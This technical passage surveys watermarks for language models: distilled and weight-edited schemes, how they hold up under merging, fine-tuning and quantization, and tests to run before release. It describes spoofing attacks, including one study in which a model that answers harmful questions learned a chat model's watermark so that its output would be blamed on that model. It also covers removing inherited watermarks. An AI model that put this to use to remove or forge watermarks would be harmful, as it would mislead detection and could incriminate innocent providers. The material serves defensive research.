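One remedy is to distil for longer. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 63%, compared with 47% for the shorter distillation. On mathematics data the figures were 81% and 48%. A third model, which learned from the watermarked teacher from the start instead of beginning as a trained GPT-2, reached 57% on web text and 91% on mathematics data. They suggest that it kept its watermark better on mathematics data because it had never learned to predict unwatermarked text. The benefit of longer distillation soon levelled off, and the watermark was more durable in a student trained on about 1.4 billion tokens than in those trained for longer. Even that much training would take a lot of compute for a large model.

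They also tried to keep the watermark out of the weights that fine-tuning changes most. They distilled a student, fine-tuned it until the watermark was gone, and identified the weights responsible. They then distilled again from the original model, keeping those weights fixed. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics, detection was 69%, compared with 55% for ordinary distillation, but after fine-tuning on web text it was 22% with either method. Keeping the weights fixed also raised the student's perplexity before any fine-tuning from 6.6 to 9.1.

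Scharff and colleagues' merge-adversarial training targets merging directly. At each step it mixes the student's current weights $\theta$ with the original weights $\theta_0$ in a random proportion, and computes the distillation loss on the mixture:

$$\alpha \sim \mathcal{U}(0.1,\, 1), \qquad \theta_M = \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0,$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p'_t \,\|\, q_t(\theta_M)\right).$$

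Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p'_t$ is the teacher's watermarked probabilities, and $q_t(\theta_M)$ is the mixture's probabilities. The target is the same for every $\alpha$, so the student has to learn a weight change that gives nearly the full watermark when only part of the change remains, without making the watermark too strong when the whole change is present.

Under SLERP merging, this raised detection by up to 51 percentage points and by 25 on average, at a 1% false-positive rate. In an equal merge of a German and a mathematical fine-tune of the watermarked model, it raised detection from 22% to 70% on German text, from 8% to 53% on mathematics and from 35% to 47% on English. The merged model's 70% on German text was well above the rate for either fine-tuned model alone (17% and 40%). Merging can therefore restore a watermark that fine-tuning has weakened, probably because averaging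 dilutes each model's fine-tuning while both models still share the watermark. The method also works for other schemes. In an equal merge with the unwatermarked model, it raised detection from about 7% to 88% for Aar and from about 2% to 87% for KTH.

This method needs more computing than ordinary distillation, about six hours on eight chips compared with four hours on four chips. Benchmark scores were about the same. But the method does almost nothing to protect the watermark against fine-tuning alone. After German fine-tuning, Scharff and colleagues detected the watermark in 17% of German texts from the model trained this way, compared with 14% for the ordinary student.

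PRO, the method of Xue and colleagues, aims to make the watermark survive both merging and fine-tuning. It replaces KGW's fixed hash with a small neural network that selects which tokens to favour based on the preceding ones. This network trains together with the student, so the rule can adapt to what the student can learn, and the detector then uses the learned rule. Training also simulates a step of fine-tuning on text full of red tokens and penalises the student if that step would weaken the watermark.

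In Xue and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, PRO improved on distilled KGW but still lost most of its watermark under fine-tuning. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unwatermarked texts, detection after an equal merge was 57% for PRO and 30% for distilled KGW. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, it was 37% and 23% on mathematics data, and 39% and 26% on code. Xue and colleagues emphasise AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. PRO's AUC after the mathematical fine-tuning is 0.81, but at the 5% threshold the detector misses 63% of the model's texts. PRO improved text quality, with a perplexity of 4.2 before any modification, compared with 4.9 for distilled KGW.

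### Editing the weights directly

Three other schemes write the watermark into the weights directly, without training the language model to imitate a teacher.

The simplest scheme, by Christ and colleagues, draws one random number for each token in the vocabulary and adds it to that token's logit at every step. The numbers are stored in a bias vector in the model's last layer. The developer detects the watermark by adding up the numbers for the tokens in a text. As with KGW at $k = 0$, the favoured tokens never change. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models normally have no bias vector in that layer, so a user who notices it can delete it and remove the watermark completely.

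GaussMark, by Block and colleagues, hides the noise in an existing weight matrix. The developer draws a random key $\xi$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and adds it to the matrix. To test a text, the developer computes the gradient $g$ of the text's log-probability under the original model, which shows how small changes to the matrix would make the text more or less likely. The test statistic is

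$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi, g\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Adding $\xi$ to the weights makes texts more likely when their gradient points in the same direction as $\xi$, so watermarked texts tend to have a high $\psi$. If a text is independent of the key, $\psi$ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, which gives a valid p-value. More noise strengthens the signal but distorts the text. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) reduces this trade-off by training the GaussMark model further, with $\psi$ as a reward and a penalty for drifting from human text or from a stronger model. It reports detection close to that of strong decoding-based watermarks at comparable text quality.

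OpenStamp adds the product of three matrices, $GSP$, to the last layer. The model's internal summary of the preceding text is a vector $h$, and the layer then adds $GSPh$ to the logits. $P$ moves passages with similar meanings close together, $S$ sorts them softly into 254 groups, and $G$ holds a green list for each group. A paraphrase therefore tends to get a similar green list. The detector averages the log of the ratio between each token's probability under the watermarked model and under the original:

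$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{p_{\text{wm}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{orig}}(x_t)}.$$

OpenStamp gives no calibrated p-value because the typical score of unwatermarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A developer has to set the threshold using sample texts, which may not resemble the texts tested later. The original weights must also stay private, because anyone who has them can subtract them from the released weights and recover the watermark.

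The next table uses Gloaguen and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B, again with a 5% false-positive rate. They did not test OpenStamp.

| | Distilled KGW | GaussMark | Bias vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before changes | 6.6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Detected before changes | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Equal merge with unwatermarked model | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
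| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

The bias vector withstands merging well because mixing it with a model without one only scales down the random numbers. GaussMark's advantage in merges depends on the set-up. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Scharff and colleagues found that GaussMark's detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 89% to 34% after an equal merge. None of the three withstands full fine-tuning on web text.

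Comparisons of text quality also conflict. In this table, GaussMark reduces fluency more than distilled KGW does, but Scharff and colleagues measured a lower perplexity for GaussMark (4.06, compared with 5.39), along with a lower detection rate. GaussMark's results depend on which matrix the developer chooses and how much noise they add, so the developer has to search for a good combination.

OpenStamp has the best durability figures in Bakshi and colleagues' own tests. After instruction tuning, they detected all of its news continuations and 70% of its answers to instructions, at a 1% false-positive rate. The corresponding detection rates were 97% and 71% for the bias vector, and 78% and 30% for GaussMark. But the LoRA corrections in this test left the last layer untouched, and that is where OpenStamp and the bias vector store their watermarks. When they fine-tuned on web text, they did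 train the last layer. Every method's detection rate fell, but OpenStamp still had the highest.

Part of OpenStamp's advantage comes from its detector. When Bakshi and colleagues scored unmodified distilled KGW with the same kind of probability ratio, the detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 96.5% to 100%. A developer can therefore use the ratio for its own investigations and keep KGW's ordinary test for cases that need a p-value.

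Direct editing requires no distillation, though OpenStamp still has to train $P$ on 1.5 million text samples. Detection takes more compute with GaussMark and OpenStamp, which both run the language model on every text they check, than with the bias vector or distilled KGW.

### Tests before release

A developer should first measure detection on the unmodified student in every domain that matters, using at least 500 texts per domain and a false-positive rate of 1% or lower. The developer can then repeat the measurement on modified copies of the student, checking perplexity each time, because a change that ruins the text is not a realistic threat.

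Quantization to four bits is the easiest test. Distilled KGW has passed it consistently, so a clear drop in detection would suggest that the watermark was already barely above the threshold, or that something is wrong with the conversion.

Testing the watermark after an equal merge with the unwatermarked original needs no training either. Scharff and colleagues compared such merges with the more realistic case of users merging the watermarked model with its own fine-tuned versions. At the same share of watermarked weights, detection was lower in the merge with the original in 93% of the SLERP settings they tried. If a student's watermark is still detectable after this merge, it will therefore probably survive ordinary merges. If it isn't, the student is a candidate for merge-adversarial training. The exceptions were in mathematics, so a model meant for mathematics needs a test with real fine-tuned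 versions. The same test is needed for TIES, a merging method that keeps only the largest weight changes, because merging with the original is not a valid substitute there.

The developer should also test whether the watermark survives 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text. With current methods it probably won't, in which case anyone with modest computing power can remove it, deliberately or not. The lower the detection rate after fine-tuning, the less the developer can conclude from the absence of a watermark in a text.

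Finally, the developer should fine-tune copies on likely uses, such as mathematics or following instructions, and test each copy on that use and on general text. If detection falls only on the new task, the watermark is missing where people will use the model. To find out why, the developer can fine-tune the unwatermarked original on the same data and apply decoding-based KGW to its output. If detection is low on that output too, the answers are too predictable to carry the watermark. If it is high, fine-tuning has erased the watermark the student learned.

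## What an inherited watermark proves about the origin of a text or a model

A watermark shows that a text matches a key, but people may also want to use it to infer where a text or a model came from. If a text of unknown origin carries the watermark, they may conclude that the watermarked model wrote it. This conclusion is weaker because other models can learn the watermark, so an imitator may have written the text. If the text comes from a rival model whose developer does not have the key, they may conclude that the rival was trained on the watermarked model's output. This inference is possible only because the rival can learn the watermark from that output and reproduce it in its own text.

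### Spoofing a chat model's watermark

Gu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two chat models. The victim was Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests. Its output was watermarked using decoding-based KGW at $k=1$ and $\delta=2$. The student was Alpaca-7B, which answers most harmful requests. The researchers trained the student on the victim's text by sampling-based distillation, then asked the models 200 questions from HarmfulQ, a set of toxic questions. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer would enable harm.

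The victim model gave no harmful answers. Alpaca gave harmful answers to 80% of the questions before distillation and 71% afterwards. The training therefore added the victim's watermark to a model that already gave harmful answers.

The detector's threshold determines whether the signature would fool anyone. The harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 and a median length of 593 tokens. A detector with a threshold of 0.01 would attribute at least half of them to the victim. A detector with a threshold of 0.000001 would not flag the median answer, whose p-value is 2,000 times too high. In 200-token slices of the answers, the median p-value was 0.04, which is too high for either detector to flag.

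A strict threshold gives less protection against long texts. A p-value of 0.002 at 593 tokens corresponds to about 179 green tokens, or 30%, compared with 148 in ordinary text. At the same 30%, a text of about 1,600 tokens would reach a p-value of one in a million. A better student can pass the strict threshold with a much shorter text. In Gu and colleagues' main experiments, the sampling-based student for the same watermark had a median p-value of $8 \times 10^{-7}$ on 200 tokens. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) extended distillation-based spoofing to SynthID, the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot.

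Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark can help to show that a language model wrote a text, for example when a school forbids machine-written essays, but that nobody should use it to blame a specific model. The first use still works when another model has learned to imitate the watermark, because that model's text is machine-written too. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, add that people could cite spoofing to evade accountability for their own text. Some watermarks encode a customer's identity, so a spoofer could incriminate an innocent customer.

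### Using two keys

A provider can make its watermark harder to learn by using more than one key. Gu and colleagues trained students on text samples, half watermarked with one key and half with another. For KGW with $k=1$, the median p-value rose from $8 \times 10^{-7}$ with a single key to about 0.01 for one key and 0.03 for the other. For Aar with $k=2$, it rose from $3 \times 10^{-17}$ to 0.003 and 0.004. For KTH, one key's p-value rose to 0.08, while the other's stayed at the minimum of $10^{-4}$.

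The KGW result is close to what simple averaging would produce. In the earlier example, the first key's green tokens have 71% of the probability when the teacher uses that key and their usual 25% when it uses the other. The average is 48%, the same share that a single key gives with $\delta=1$. Gu and colleagues' sampling-based student for $\delta=1$ had a median p-value of 0.02, which is between the two p-values in the experiment.

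The drawback is that the detector has to try every key, which makes a chance match more likely. A simple correction is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of keys. With two keys, the p-value of a typical watermarked text would rise from $4 \times 10^{-18}$ to $8 \times 10^{-18}$, which hardly matters. But a short or predictable text with a p-value of 0.008 would end up at 0.016 and no longer be detected at a 1% threshold.

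### Telling spoofed text from genuine text

Gloaguen and colleagues leave the watermark as it is and look for traces of how the imitator learned it. Genuine watermarking software applies the correct green list after every context, however rare, but an imitator learns the lists mainly for contexts common in its training text. In spoofed text, the choice of green tokens therefore depends on how common the surrounding word sequence is.

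The test starts with a text that the ordinary detector has already flagged. For each token, it records whether the token is green and how often the token and its $k$ predecessors occur together in a large collection of web text, which stands in for the imitator's unknown training data. It then computes the correlation $S$ between the two.

Genuine text can show a correlation as well, because common sequences tend to be predictable and leave the watermark little room to act. To allow for this, the provider gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, lets it write a new watermarked continuation, and compares the correlations:

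$$Z = \frac{S_{\text{suspect}} - S_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{1/T_{\text{suspect}} + 1/T_{\text{new}}}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in each continuation. If the suspect text is genuine, $Z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value far from zero is evidence of spoofing. A false positive in this test is a genuine text that the provider calls spoofed.

The table shows how much of the spoofed text the test caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The spoofed text came from Pythia 1.4B models distilled from Llama 2 7B with the KGW watermark.

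| Length of text | Caught, $k=1$ | Caught, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 48% | 57% |
| 1,000 tokens | 86% | 91% |
| 2,000 tokens | 100% | 100% |

The test needs a lot of text. Gloaguen and colleagues got enough by joining continuations of 50 to 400 tokens from the same source, so a provider would need either one long document or several texts that it knows come from the same source. For a single answer of about 500 tokens, the test misses around half of the spoofs, so passing it is weak evidence that a text is genuine. The test also has no theoretical guarantee of catching spoofs, and Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a spoofer who learns the green lists adaptively might avoid leaving the traces it detects.

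The ordinary detector's threshold also helps here. Gloaguen and colleagues tested a text for spoofing only if its green-token count was at least four standard deviations above the expected number, a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The median harmful answer from the Alpaca student would have fallen below that threshold.

### Why spoofing matters less for open weights

Spoofing can damage a company that hosts a model because the company controls what the model writes. If a harmful text carries the watermark, the company's safeguards appear to have failed. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control at release. Users can fine-tune the model to answer harmful requests, and if the watermark survives, the harmful text carries a genuine watermark. Spoofing adds little to what these users can already do, and even a genuine watermark does not show who ran the model or how they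 had modified it.

Gloaguen and colleagues' test would also be less useful for a model with a distilled watermark. Such a model is itself a student, so its genuine text should show the same dependence on common contexts as a spoofer's.

A developer with both hosted and open-weight models should give them different watermark keys. If they share a key, anyone can use the open-weight model to generate text with the hosted model's watermark, without training a spoofing model.

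### Tracing a model to its teacher

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) studies how to infer a student's teacher from the student's watermark. Radioactivity is the detectable trace that watermarked training text leaves in a model. Unlike in watermark distillation, the developer is not trying to make the student learn the watermark, and watermarked text may make up only a small part of the training data.

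In its main experiment, "Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" fine-tunes a student, Llama 1 7B, on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text from Llama 2-Chat 7B. The watermarked text consists of 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, generated with KGW at $k=2$ and $\delta=3$. The ordinary detector works poorly on the student's writing. The green lists for different contexts are unrelated, so the student prefers green tokens only after contexts that occurred in the watermarked training text, and all other tokens add noise.

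Sander and colleagues therefore chose the contexts. When they had access to the student's weights, they fed the student watermarked text from the teacher and scored the token it predicted at each position. When they could see only the student's answers, they prompted it with the teacher's instructions and scored only tokens whose preceding context also appeared in the teacher's watermarked text.

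They also scored far more tokens than a normal detector does. Suppose a student chooses green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%. A 200-token text would then have two extra green tokens on average, which gives a p-value of about 0.37. With access to the weights, they scored 225,000 predictions. The same bias would produce 2,250 extra green tokens over that many predictions, which is 11 standard deviations and gives a p-value below $10^{-27}$.

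The results depend on which texts the teacher model's owner has access to. The first column gives results for an owner who has a record of the texts used in training, and the second for an owner who tests with other watermarked text.

| Access to the student | Training texts known | Training texts unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | $p < 10^{-30}$ with 1% watermarked | $p < 10^{-5}$ with 5% watermarked |
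| Answers only | $p < 10^{-10}$ with 1% watermarked | $p < 10^{-5}$ with 10% watermarked |

Such extreme p-values are meaningful only if the test excludes text copied from the prompt. A watermarked prompt is full of green tokens, and a student that repeats phrases from it will appear watermarked. Sander and colleagues got an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ for a model that had never seen watermarked text when they did not exclude contexts that appear in the prompt. Excluding them raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

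Pooling can also reveal traces that further training has made too weak to detect in single texts. Sander and colleagues took a student trained on 10% watermarked text and fine-tuned it again on human-written conversations. The p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence.

### Watermarks with a context width of 3

*TextSeal*, which Meta researchers published in May 2026, applies this kind of test to reasoning traces, the long reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and each student was a copy of Qwen2.5-3B trained on roughly 2,000 to 2,400 watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. The watermark was Aar, SynthID, or the paper's own scheme, a version of Aar that switches randomly between two keys. All three had a context width of 3.

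The students inherited all three watermarks, with p-values of about $10^{-25}$ for Aar, $10^{-14}$ for SynthID and $10^{-36}$ for the new scheme. The exponents are only a rough guide, since another comparison in the same paper gives $10^{-110}$ for the new scheme. The students' scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, so they acquired some of the teacher's skill along with its watermark.

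This is compatible with the results of Gu and colleagues, whose students barely learned Aar at $k=3$. Their median p-values of 0.1 and 0.006 are for single texts of 200 tokens, while the test in *TextSeal* pools at least 1.4 million predictions. With that many predictions, an average score less than 1% above chance is enough for a p-value of $10^{-25}$. In a 200-token text, the same excess would give a p-value of about 0.45.

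Detection also depends on which contexts the test pools. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a student on 200,000 watermarked answers and searched for the watermark in a million tokens of the student's own writing. At a context width of 3, they did not detect SynthID (p = 0.64) or KGW (p = 0.14). Many three-token contexts in the student's own writing are new to the student, whereas each prediction in the *TextSeal* test follows a context that the student has seen in training.

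A context width of 3 may therefore suit a company that hosts its model and wants to trace copies without making spoofing easy. Gloaguen and colleagues could not reliably spoof KGW by distillation at that width, although another spoofing method worked when the watermark's bias was stronger. But the company would need access to the suspected copy's predictions. If a rival sells only finished answers, Pan and colleagues' results suggest that even a million tokens of text may show no trace of the watermark.

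### What a match says about the student

A positive test on a student shows that text with the watermark probably reached its training data, but not how it got there. The developer may have collected the text from the teacher on purpose, or picked it up from the web. Sander and colleagues also mention that people paid to write training examples may use a chatbot to write them. If the watermark is in open weights, the suspect model may also be a modified copy of those weights. Records of what the teacher wrote for a particular customer can help narrow this down, because a test on those texts should give a much stronger signal if the customer trained on them.

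The p-value does not measure how much the student copied. It falls as the tester scores more predictions, so a large test may give a very small p-value even if only a small share of the text was watermarked.

Failing to detect a watermark is weak evidence that no copying took place. The watermarked share of the training data may have been too small, or the watermark's context too wide. Pan and colleagues also found that traces weaken when a student learns from several teachers with different watermarks. Inherited watermarks are also easy to remove deliberately. Pan and colleagues removed them for both schemes in their main tests, and the student lost little of what it had learned.
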